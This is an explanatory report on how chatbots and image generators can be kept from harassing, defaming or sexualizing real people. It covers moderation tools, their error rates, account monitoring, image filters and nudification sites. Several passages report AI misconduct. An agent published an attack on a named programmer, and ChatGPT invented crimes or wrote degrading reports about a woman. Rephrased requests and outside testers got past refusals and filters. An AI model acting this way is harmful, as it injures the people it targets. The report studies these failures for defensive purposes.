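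Fiction is a particular problem. *AILuminate*, the safety benchmark, lets characters in a story say things that a chatbot may not say itself. That is sensible for a film about a bank robbery, but less so for a story about a thieving teacher who has the same name and school as the user's own teacher. Her pupils will recognize her even if the story is labeled as fiction.

Some tools also distinguish between living and dead people. *AILuminate* protects the reputations of living people and allows damaging falsehoods about anyone who died at least 25 years ago. People who died more recently fall into neither group, although falsehoods about them can still hurt their families.

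### Judging the harm

Open abuse is easier to recognize than implied abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work showing that standard toxicity classifiers do worse on implied hatred, and that GPT-4o, now an old model, often misread hateful metaphors. That work concerns hatred of groups, and abuse of one person may be harder to recognize because its meaning can depend on something only the sender and recipient know. For example, "I like the red door" looks like a pleasant remark, but it can be a threat if the recipient moved house last week to get away from the sender.

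People disagree about such messages too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) notes that "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" can be neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice. It also cites a study in which people prone to putting themselves down labelled significantly more messages as harmful. Classifiers learn from labels like these, so their classifications partly reflect who did the labelling.

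In the Instagram study, two people labelled each message and agreed on 97.2% of them. Almost all the messages were innocent, so two people who rarely flagged anything would agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.112. A third person settled the disagreements, so the labels treated as correct for the hardest messages depend largely on one person's judgment.

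The difficulty with accusations is finding out whether they are true. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a page describing Meta's classifier for screening chatbots' inputs and outputs, notes that judging defamation may require up-to-date factual knowledge.

### The same request from opposite people

Purpose is the hardest thing to recognize, and these invented pairs show how little the wording may help.

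| Request | Legitimate user | Harmful user |
|---|---|---|
| Turn two years of messages and sightings into a dated timeline | A woman asking a court for protection from a man who follows her | The man, who wants to learn her routine |
| Find a former tenant's new address | A landlord who owes her a deposit | The ex-partner she moved away from |
| Make a message to a woman sound friendlier | A father arranging to collect his children | A man whom a court has ordered not to contact her |
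| Rank these insults from mildest to cruellest | A mother showing a school what her son's classmates call him | A classmate choosing what to write next |

A chatbot does not always have to work out whether the person typing is a victim preparing evidence for court or a stalker. It can write a record of what happened, with dates and witnesses, for either of them and decline to predict where the victim will be next Tuesday, which the court does not need to know. The record alone would still give a stalker some help.

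*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of this kind. Its benchmark has 115 sets of requests covering seven areas, including harassment and the misuse of private information. Each set contains a benign and a malicious version of one task, an ambiguous version in between, and four paraphrases of the ambiguous version.

On average, 53% of the ambiguous requests got a safe answer in all five wordings. Another 21% got an unsafe answer every time, and the remaining 25% got answers that varied with the wording. So a user who gets a refusal may get help by innocently rephrasing the question. These averages cover all seven areas and include several small or old models. The exact percentages are uncertain because another AI model graded the answers, and its harm scores on the ambiguous requests differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale of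 0 to 3.

Harassment was one of the two areas where models were most consistently safe across the three versions of a task, and private information was one of the two where they were least so. This makes sense if models react largely to hostile language, since a request to humiliate someone usually sounds hostile and a request for their address doesn't.

A model may recognize the danger in a request and still answer it unsafely. Uppaal and colleagues took ambiguous requests that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model what kind of answer would be appropriate. Some models, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although they had not given one. Keeping answers general did not reliably make them safe either. Of the high-level answers to ambiguous requests, 58% were unsafe, compared with 19% when the model first turned the request into a safer task. For the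 landlord, a safer task might be writing a letter that the tenant's old letting agent could forward. He could return the deposit, and an ex-partner who asked the same thing would not learn where she lives.

Judging purpose is less of a problem with agents, because when an agent is about to publish an essay about a named man, it is already clear that the text is going to other people. OpenAI's moderation service can check text that a model passes to its tools, so a developer could hold any post about a real person until someone approves it. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh, published its post without such a check. Intent matters even less when a chatbot invents a crime unasked, because the system then needs evidence about the claim.

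### A hundred polite messages

Researchers usually define cyberbullying by intentional harm, repetition and an imbalance of power, according to *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026). A single message seldom shows any of these. "Good morning, I hope you slept well" is kind the first time a man sends it to a woman, but the hundredth such message can be harassment if she has begged him to stop. If he asks a chatbot to write the messages, each request looks like a shy person's request for help with a text.

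A message read on its own can also make an innocent person look guilty. "I'll kill you if you tell me the ending" looks like a threat to a reader who hasn't seen the earlier messages about a television series.

The evidence of a campaign may also be spread across several chats, accounts or companies. If the man starts a new chat every morning, the chatbot may have no record of the other 99 messages. If he has two accounts, the company has to work out that both are his. If he uses two companies' chatbots, neither company can see the whole campaign unless they share data about their users. And if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, no company sees any of it.

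Modern language models can read long histories as a whole, and *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends judging whole sessions and users rather than single sentences. Common tools still mostly make narrower judgments. For example, the standard instructions for Llama Guard 4, given in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, include the conversation but tell the model to assess only the last message. That works well for deciding whether to block a reply, but it doesn't assess whether the whole conversation has become a campaign against someone.

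*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared several moderation models on entire conversations, though not specifically on harassment. A small version of Llama Guard 3 did poorly on human-written conversations, while Qwen3Guard, another open-weight model, separated the risky ones from the rest almost perfectly. Some current tools can therefore assess long conversations. But Qwen3Guard can only judge the conversation it receives, and the man with the good-morning messages may only have short ones.

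### What the tools count as harassment

The best-known moderation tools don't agree on what to look for, and none has a category for targeting an identifiable person.

| Tool | Where harassment fits | Does the target have to be a real individual? | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | Harassment, and harassment with threats of violence or serious harm | No, "any target" counts | Defamation, disclosure of private details, harassment in images |
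| Llama Guard 4 | No category of its own; parts appear under non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, defamation and privacy | Only for defamation, which requires a living person | Most personal insults |
| *AILuminate* | Much the same as Llama Guard, with psychological abuse and the sharing of intimate content without consent added | Only for defamation, which requires a living person | Insults about someone's job, politics or criminal history; repeated contact |

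Neither OpenAI's nor Llama Guard's definitions cover all three of these sentences about an accountant: "She is a pathetic, boring little woman", "She stole £9,000 from a client", and "She leaves the gym alone at 7.15 on Tuesdays". OpenAI's harassment category fits the first. Llama Guard's defamation category fits the second if it is false, and its privacy category probably fits the third. A developer could use both tools.

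OpenAI's harassment category also covers abuse of groups as well as individuals, and its documentation gives chess players as an example of such a group. A flag therefore doesn't mean that the text is about an identifiable person, and a company would need a separate check to find that out.

*AILuminate* is a test for chatbots rather than a filter, but its definitions matter here because Meta based Llama Guard's categories on the same family of definitions. Its official test has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards. Raters are supposed to assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous, which is fair to the chatbot but makes the test least informative about requests like those in the pairs above. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 consists of single exchanges and leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, so a chatbot could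 earn the top grade without being tested on whether it would help with the hundredth good-morning message.

### How well the tools do

Published results range from excellent to poor, largely because the tests measure different things. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports scores for a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 and still offered in June 2026. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes a newer detector for harmful dialogue, which first identifies the topic and warning signs, then judges severity and type. Lu and colleagues compared their own detector with two older kinds of classifier.

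| System | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | Public text samples | 0.832 for harassment and 0.637 for threatening harassment, where 1 is perfect |
| Llama Guard 4, in NVIDIA | Meta's own test set, English text, 13 hazards | Catches 69% of violations and wrongly flags 11% of safe answers |
| *Calling the Bluff* | 9,000 examples, mostly from more than 20 dialogue safety benchmarks | 0.934 to 0.949 for the type of harm, where 1 is perfect |
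| Detector by Lu and colleagues | 7,525 private Instagram messages, 40 of them harassing | Catches 24 of 40 and wrongly flags 109 |
| Older toxicity classifier, same study | The same messages | Catches 13 of 40 and wrongly flags 135 |
| Vote among 30 older classifiers, same study | The same messages | Catches 16 of 40 and wrongly flags 82 |

OpenAI's scores summarize how well the model balances missed cases against false alarms across all thresholds. Threatening harassment scored lowest of the 13 categories, which is worrying because it is among the most urgent. The scores depend on how common each kind of content was in the test, so the low score may partly reflect a shortage of examples.

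The Instagram study is the most realistic of these tests, because it used real private messages in which harassment was rare. A language model checked each message with the previous 50 as context, and a second pass reviewed any message the first had flagged. The detector's accuracy was 98.3%, lower than the 99.5% that a program that never flagged anything would have scored, since only 40 of the messages were harassing. Only 18% of the messages the detector flagged were actually harassment.

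*Calling the Bluff* reports its results as an F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a system catches with the share of its flags that are right. Lu and colleagues' detector scored 0.28 for harassment on that measure. The tasks and models differ, but the rarity of harassment in real messages probably explains much of the gap between the results. Even 0.28 may be too high, because Lu and colleagues refined their instructions over dozens of rounds using results from the same messages they used for the final test. A stronger current model might do better, though true cases would be just as rare.

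### One harassing chat in 10,000

When harassment is rare, even a fairly accurate classifier can flag far more innocent chats than harassing ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose users have 100 million chats that mention a private person, and 1 in 10,000 is harassment. That makes 10,000 harassing chats and 99,990,000 innocent ones. A classifier that catches 95% of the harassment and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9,500 harassing chats and 999,900 innocent ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01%, the number of innocent chats flagged would fall to 9,999.

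| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing chats caught | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Harassing chats missed | 500 | 500 |
| Innocent chats flagged | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All flags | 1,009,400 | 19,499 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, more than 99 of every 100 flags are mistakes, even though the classifier sounds very accurate. Catching the remaining 500 harassing chats would hardly change that share. As a rule of thumb, about half the flags are right when the false-alarm rate is as low as the frequency of harassment, here 1 in 10,000.

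The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A warning does little harm, but at the 1% rate about 105 innocent users would get one for every harasser. A woman writing a police statement might stop if she got a notice accusing her of harassment. A neutral message would be better, perhaps one that explained how to record evidence and asked the user to leave out home addresses. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the company typically responds to a problem by warning the user or blocking the reply, may prevent the user from sharing the chat, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances. Favoring the milder responses makes sense when most flagged users would be innocent.

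Human review of every flag would be expensive. At three minutes each, a million flags would take about 50,000 hours. If the chats all happened in one week, the company would need roughly 1,260 full-time reviewers, compared with 24 at the lower false-alarm rate. Those reviewers would also read nearly a million innocent chats, each mentioning a private person who never agreed to it.

An automatic ban is indefensible at a 1% false-positive rate and still hard to defend at 0.01%, because the company would ban about one innocent user for every harasser. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation to treat moderation scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block. A ban should require more evidence than one flag, such as a pattern of requests about the same person or a credible report from that person.

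A second check can reduce mistakes, but the gain is limited because classifiers tend to misjudge the same messages. If two classifiers each wrongly flagged 1% of innocent chats and their errors were unrelated, both would flag only 0.01%. In the Instagram study, a second pass cut false alarms by only 30%, from 156 to 109, and the researchers suspect that it also discarded some indirect harassment. Kath and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement in which small, fast models screen everything and a large one examines only the doubtful cases, but the large model still has to classify those cases correctly.

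Requiring several flags on one account has the same weakness. If the classifier's errors were unrelated, it would flag all three of an innocent user's chats one time in a million and all three of a harasser's about 86% of the time. But a stalking victim who updates her evidence every week will look suspicious every week, and lawyers and crime reporters would have the same problem.

### Watching accounts instead of messages

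A company can still notice some campaigns only by looking at the whole account. In a report on misuse of its services, OpenAI said it looks at patterns in the behaviour of threat actors, such as organized criminals and political influence operations, "rather than isolated model interactions", according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff then examine the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

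OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which let ChatGPT take account of earlier chats. These are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, kept for a limited time and used only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In tests about harming others across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% with the summaries on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so the rise could have been, for example, from 30% to 46% or from 60% to 91%.

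The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They might help with a user who, over several weeks, describes plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. They seem less likely to help with humiliation that contains no threat, like the scored reports that Jane Doe's former boyfriend allegedly had ChatGPT write about her. The summaries can also be wrong. They scored well for factuality in OpenAI's evaluations, averaging 4.34 out of 5, but a summary that mistook a victim for her stalker would affect her later chats too.

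Extending this approach to harassment would require more memory. To notice that a user has written a hundred polite messages to the same woman, the system would have to remember whom each user writes about, what nicknames the user gives them, and whether they have asked the user to stop. Across millions of users, this would create a vast record of private relationships, including those of people who have never used the product. A hacker, a prying employee or a government could misuse it. Users who knew about the record might also stop confiding in the chatbot, and victims of abuse have more reason than most to worry about who can read what they write.

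OpenAI already uses personal data such as prompts to prevent misuse, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. If a company goes further for harms short of violence, a reasonable compromise would be to start a record on a user only after a serious flag or a complaint, keep it for a fixed period, and let the user challenge it. The company would miss some inconspicuous harassment campaigns, but it would keep no file on nearly everyone else.

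Even extensive monitoring can fail when someone opens another account. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister about the perpetrator of the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the perpetrator's account for violence in June 2025, after an automated flag and a human review. It had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but discovered a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. A company is unlikely to do better in cases that seem less serious, such as a man who sends unwanted good-morning messages.

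Complaints from the people being harassed could make the classifier's flags much more reliable. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, each naming a different user, and half are justified. The same classifier, with its 95% catch rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would correctly flag 475 accounts and wrongly flag 5, so 99% of its flags would be right. Real disputes are messier, and the false-alarm rate would surely be higher. Even if it rose to 20%, about 83% of the flags would be right, and reviewers would have 575 accounts to read instead of a million chats. They would still have to watch for stalkers who report their own victims.

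## How can an image generator avoid sexualizing a real person?

Software can recognize a sexualized picture more easily than a harassing message. For example, if a woman is clothed in the uploaded photograph and naked in the result, the generator has undressed her. A company can also refuse certain edits for everyone, without working out who is in the picture or what the user intends.

Image generators usually check a request in several stages. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model reads the request first and can refuse it. Another model then checks the text together with any uploaded picture, and later the finished image before the user sees it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

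### Filtering the wording

A text filter can save compute by stopping a request before the generator runs. It catches explicit requests to undress someone, like those many Grok users made. A crude filter also blocks a nurse who wants a diagram for a leaflet on breast examination, and it misses requests that are worded indirectly or split into several innocent-looking edits.

Names make it easier to protect celebrities than private people. A model trained on thousands of labelled pictures of a pop star may be able to draw her from her name alone, so the company can block sexual requests that include her name. The training data probably has no labelled pictures of a particular dental nurse, so her name would produce only a generic woman. But a user who uploads the nurse's photograph has no reason to type her name, so blocking names wouldn't stop him.

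### Refusing photographs of real people

A stricter company can reject any upload that seems to show a real person. In February 2026, ByteDance's Jimeng app, which offers the video model Seedance 2.0 in China, stopped accepting realistic photos or videos of people as reference material, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance's video editor, CapCut, also blocks Seedance input images that contain real faces.

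Blocking every image that contains a realistic face protects a nurse as well as a pop star, because the software doesn't need to know whose face it is. But this has serious drawbacks. It stops a job applicant from changing the background of her portrait, and it stops people from using realistic AI-generated faces, since software can't reliably tell those from photographs.

OpenAI's video app Sora restricted uploads of pictures of photorealistic people when it launched in September 2025, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). By March 2026 the app accepted such pictures if the user stated that everyone in them had consented. OpenAI explained that people wanted to make videos from photographs of family and friends. Any company with a ban like ByteDance's will probably face the same demand.

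### Matching faces against a list

Face-matching software turns a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for people on a list. It could stop a user from editing a photograph of a senator even if the user never typed the senator's name. It would also stop people who look like the senator from editing photographs of themselves, and perhaps stop the senator from doing so too.

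In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang explained in 2025 that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough" to protect from its image generator, so it created a list that people could join to opt out. Everyone has the same option, but a dental nurse is unlikely to hear of the list until someone has already altered her photograph. Joining such schemes can also require sensitive information, which a woman hiding from a stalker may not want to share. YouTube, for example, requires creators to provide government identification, a short video of their face and consent to biometric processing before they can use its tool that searches videos for their face.

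Famous people can also negotiate protections with OpenAI, but private individuals such as dental nurses have no one to do this for them. After Sora users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, he raised the matter, and in October 2025 OpenAI issued a joint statement on likeness protections with him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, two talent agencies and the agents' trade association, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

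Even if every private person enrolled, false matches would make the list unworkable. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. With 10,000 celebrities on the list, about 1% of photographs of unlisted people would match someone. With 10 million people, the average photograph would produce ten false matches, and the company would block nearly every photograph. More accurate software would allow a longer list, but the company would then hold an enormous database of faces.

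### Comparing the result with the original

Checking the finished picture works however the user worded the request. The check is more useful if the software also compares the picture with the original to see whether it shows more of the person's body. A beach photograph, for example, already contains bare skin, and brightening it adds none.

The detectors miss some sexual images and flag others that aren't sexual. *VisualErase* (2026), which tests its own method for removing nudity from a model, found that NudeNet, a common nudity detector, frequently flagged censored or non-explicit pictures. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complains that the company's programming interface rejected finished images as sexual, though the same requests always succeeded in ChatGPT.

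The best recent figures come from OpenAI, which tested Images 2.5 on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the larger version of the model, 0.52% of the sexual prompts led to a forbidden image that the user would have seen, compared with 1.04% for the faster version and 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages would match one, two and four images from a test of 193 prompts, so the apparent improvement may be luck. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The figures also cover all sexual content, not just pictures of real people.

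In OpenAI's tests on sexual videos that used someone's likeness, Sora's filters blocked 98.4% of the unsafe videos and allowed 97.6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI chose difficult prompts for these tests, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer mistakes.

Even a small failure rate matters when an image generator is widely used. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026). If one request in 100,000 were an attempt to sexualize a real person, and 0.5% to 1% of those succeeded, 200 to 400 such pictures would get through each week. That is a tiny fraction of what Grok posted in January, but each one could still show somebody's colleague. Users can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A company therefore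 needs to suspend accounts that keep making such requests, even when it has blocked every one.

OpenAI's own tests may also miss weaknesses that outsiders find. In June 2026, outside testers told the BBC that ChatGPT could still produce nude deepfakes of real people (bdnews24, 2026).

### Refusing to make clothes more revealing

A nudity detector would have missed many of the Grok pictures, because the women in them wore bikinis. A better rule is to refuse any edit that removes clothing from a person in an uploaded photograph or makes it more revealing. X announced a version of this rule for the @Grok account in January. The rule does not require the software to identify anyone, guess the user's motive or check consent, so private people get the same protection as celebrities.

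This rule blocks some harmless requests. A woman can't see how she would look in a swimsuit before she buys it, and a swimwear company can't dress its own paid model. These are minor inconveniences compared with what happened to Maddie, the student whom strangers depicted in a bikini. A shop could still offer virtual fitting through a separate service that verifies its customers. For a general-purpose chatbot, the rule is probably the best single one.

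The generator still needs sensible definitions of what counts as sexualized or degrading. Removing a headscarf exposes only hair, but it may humiliate a woman who never appears in public without one. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online harms, points out that ideas of what is sexualized or degrading vary across cultures. It also describes Grok users who asked the chatbot to put a woman in a niqab or make her fat. A rule against revealing clothes or a nudity detector would allow both edits.

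### Verifying consent

Sora had the most ambitious consent system of any major video generator. People could record their face and voice and choose who could put them in videos. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they could withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete every video that included them, even other users' drafts. At launch, Sora was supposed to block videos of any real person who had not opted in.

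That default protected private people much better than an opt-out list would have. The nurse was protected even without knowing that Sora existed. But the default also stopped people from making satirical videos of a president who had not agreed to appear.

OpenAI later weakened the arrangement by accepting photographs on the user's word. In *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), it promised stricter filters for videos made from these photographs than for those made with a verified likeness, which was sensible because users could lie.

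OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). It had published those promises the day before, and it ended the service on 26 April.

Other companies now offer similar features. In May 2026, YouTube began introducing avatars built from one recording of a creator's face and voice (PPC Land, *YouTube brings Gemini Omni and personal avatars to Shorts*). Google's video editor for workplaces followed in July with avatars that users verify through their Google accounts (Google, *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar*, 2026). Users of Google's Gemini app can re-record or delete their avatar (Google, *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*). ByteDance asks people to record themselves live before it creates an avatar of them.

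These systems can establish that the person in front of the camera agreed to something. They protect other people only if users can't upload a stranger's photograph elsewhere in the same product. They also can't detect coercion, and an abusive man may well be able to make his partner record her face. It would be safer to allow avatars only in nonsexual videos, whatever the user has agreed to.

### Changing the model itself

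Besides placing these checks around a model, developers can try to make it unable to draw naked bodies. The simplest approach is to leave nudity out of the training data, though doing this thoroughly is laborious. ISD notes that developers of open-weight image models have typically relied on huge collections of pictures gathered automatically from the web, in which researchers have found pornography and nonconsensual sexual images. OpenAI filters explicit material out of its training data, but its system card does not measure how much difference this makes. A model trained without nudity can still draw people in bikinis, because its training data will include many pictures of people at the beach.

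Another approach, concept erasure, alters a trained model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. *VisualErase* used 109 pairs of images to erase nudity from an old version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Each pair matched a nude image with a clothed one that kept the same identity, pose and scene, so the model could learn to change only the nudity. The paper also reports erasing Taylor Swift's likeness.

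Erasure remains unreliable. According to *AEGIS* (2026), existing methods still do not reliably remove nudity when a tester writes prompts intended to bring it back. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some methods that retrain the model resist such prompts well but degrade unrelated images and need a lot of computing power, while methods that edit the parameters directly need less computing power but often fail. *Z-Erase* (2026) adapts erasure to a newer type of image model and can remove celebrities as well as nudity, but in its own comparison an older method left less nudity behind.

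Erasing identities from a model does little to protect private people. Engineers can break the link between Taylor Swift's name and her face because the model has learned that link. The model has usually learned nothing about a private person such as a nurse, whose face comes from a photograph the user uploads. Erasing nudity from the model protects her much better, because it applies to whoever is in the picture.

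### Altering photographs before posting them

Some researchers have built software that people can use to protect their own photographs. It adds noise too faint for a person to notice, which is supposed to make AI edits fail. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these tools against nudification. It used pictures of 648 invented adults, because making nude images of real people for an experiment would have been unethical even with their permission.

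They scored each result with two detectors:

protection score = 1 − (n + e)/2

Here n is 1 if software finds an exposed intimate body part and 0 if it doesn't, and e measures exposed skin from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means neither detector found anything. The table gives average scores for the version of each tool designed to protect the body.

| Protection | The edit it was prepared for | Two other edits |
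|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.37 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 to 0.28 |

AdvPaint worked very well when it protected exactly the part of the picture that was later edited, but its score fell to 0.28 as the mismatch between the protected and edited areas grew. A person posting a holiday photograph can't know how a stranger will edit it. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection on the edit they were prepared for.

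PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint did make the person much harder to recognize, cutting a measure of facial similarity from about 0.60 to about 0.10 on that edit. Qiwei and colleagues consider this insufficient if the picture is still sexualized. It would probably reduce the harm, but a former partner could still identify her by posting the image with her name.

Earlier tests made these tools look better because they mostly involved harmless edits, such as placing someone at a gaming convention, and measured how much the pixels changed. One standard pixel measure had a correlation of only −0.16 with nudity. All the *BODYBENCH* tests used one old version of Stable Diffusion, so the results might differ on newer models, but there is no good reason to expect tools that failed against an old model to protect against newer ones. The tools also do nothing for photographs that are already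 online or that friends post. It would be irresponsible to tell people that such software makes their pictures safe.

### Models that anyone can alter

Most of the safeguards above depend on a company that runs the model. Users can run an open-weight model without going through a company, and can even retrain it to restore what its developers left out.

A user can also adapt an image model to draw a particular person by adding a small file, usually made with a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), that leaves most of the model unchanged. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, found that by the end of 2024, users of Civitai, a website for sharing image models, had tagged 34,439 such models "Celebrity", and that these had been downloaded almost 15 million times. The researchers also labelled 2,083 models of identifiable people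 on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site, and found that 96% depicted women.

The "celebrity" tag was misleading, because one person it was applied to had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some creators reported using only about 20 photographs to make a model, fewer than many people have on social media. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, so they can't say how many of the downloads led to sexual images. Only 0.2% of the models were tagged "nude", though 14.5% were tagged "sexy", and Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave creators a reason to avoid explicit tags.

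The uploads were concentrated. Of the 2,804 people who had shared at least one of the models, one had uploaded 975, so banning the most active uploaders would have removed many of them quickly. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned all models of real people. Two months later, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

### Nudification services

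Most people who want a fake nude image of a colleague don't need to learn any of this, because websites will make one for them. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 such sites in 2025. Wired reported that the sites had a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month and might be earning up to $36 million a year. That figure is the top of a wide range, because outsiders can't see how many visitors pay. Indicator had estimated that 18 of the sites made between $2.6 million and $18.4 million over six months.

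ISD found 181 nudifier sites in March 2026, with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month. Some charged as little as a dollar a picture. Of the 163 that seemed to be accessible from the UK, only two verified that visitors were adults. The customers' targets include children. In a survey by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said that someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*.

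ISD counted about twice as many sites as the earlier study, and the average per site was about 220,000 visitors in both, so the higher total doesn't show that the market doubled in a year. ISD also included face-swapping sites and general photo editors with weak safeguards, so some visitors surely came for other reasons. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* is a better guide to growth. It found that visits to ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025. Demand seems to be large and persistent, but not growing quickly.

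Nudification services are becoming more harmful. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* describes sites that turn one photograph into a short explicit video.

### Pressure on the companies these services rely on

Nudification sites need advertising, payments and hosting, and many get them from well-known companies. ISD found no evidence that the payment and hosting firms knew what they were supporting.

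Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, a nudification app, in June 2025 to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Indicator then found at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudification tools on those platforms between 10 September and late 2025. Even if Meta sues an advertiser, it still needs to reject such ads before they run. Some should have been easy to catch, since ISD found more than 600 identical ones aimed at British users between April and July 2025.

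Better advertising controls would have a limited effect. Display ads accounted for only 2.7% of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's study between December 2025 and February 2026, and social media for 3.6%. Unpaid search results brought in 25%, so Google and Bing could probably reduce traffic more by removing the sites from their results. Just over half of the visits were direct, although some of those visitors may have first learned of the site from an ad.

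App stores have had clearer success. In March 2026 ISD easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but by June it could no longer find them with the same searches. People can still open nudification websites on their phones. Both stores also sell Telegram Stars, a currency that many nudification bots on the messaging service Telegram accept as payment.

Payment firms have less power over these sites than they had over Civitai, which wanted to remain a respectable business. ISD found references to Square on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20, but did not check whether the sites could take payments through those firms. Some pages that looked like ordinary card checkouts routed the money through cryptocurrency. Losing card payments would still deter casual customers, who may not want to buy cryptocurrency for a single picture.

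Hosting looks like a better target because a few companies provide much of it. Cloudflare, which delivers websites and protects them from attacks, served 104 of ISD's 181 sites. In Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 sites, and 53 let people sign in with a Google account. Operators can switch providers quickly, so the big companies would have to act together.

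Companies like Cloudflare have good reason to be cautious about cutting off a general photo editor that some customers misuse, since a mistake can take down an entire lawful site. Some people object for this reason to such companies deciding what stays online, but the risk is a poor reason to keep serving a site that advertises that it can undress ex-girlfriends in photos.

Courts can also act against the operators directly. In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. That is a good result for a city government, although it did not affect most of the market.

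Suing is difficult because 80% of the domains in ISD's sample hid their owners' details. One busy service had registered companies in both England and Belize, and chose Estonian law for its terms of service. But the market has fewer operators than it seems. When ISD examined 28 of the sites, it found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator. An investigator who identifies one operator can ask hosts, domain registrars and payment firms to drop all of its sites at once, which would be much harder to recover from than losing a single domain.

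## When is a company liable in the United States for what its chatbot says about someone?

Courts in the United States have so far treated false accusations by chatbots as ordinary defamation, which is mostly a matter of state law. The person accused has to prove that the output was a false statement of fact about them, that someone else received it, that the company was at fault and, in most cases, that they suffered harm. OpenAI won a Georgia case in May 2025 after a judge examined the evidence. In 2026 two other judges refused to throw out suits against Google, but neither has decided whether Google is liable.

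### How far the cases have got

A suit like this usually faces two tests before any trial. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would make a valid claim. If they would, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to decide.

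Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a real legal complaint accused him of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. In January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court let his case go ahead. Its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* was a single paragraph that gave no reasons. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds, as Tedone explained in *AI one year on* (2026).

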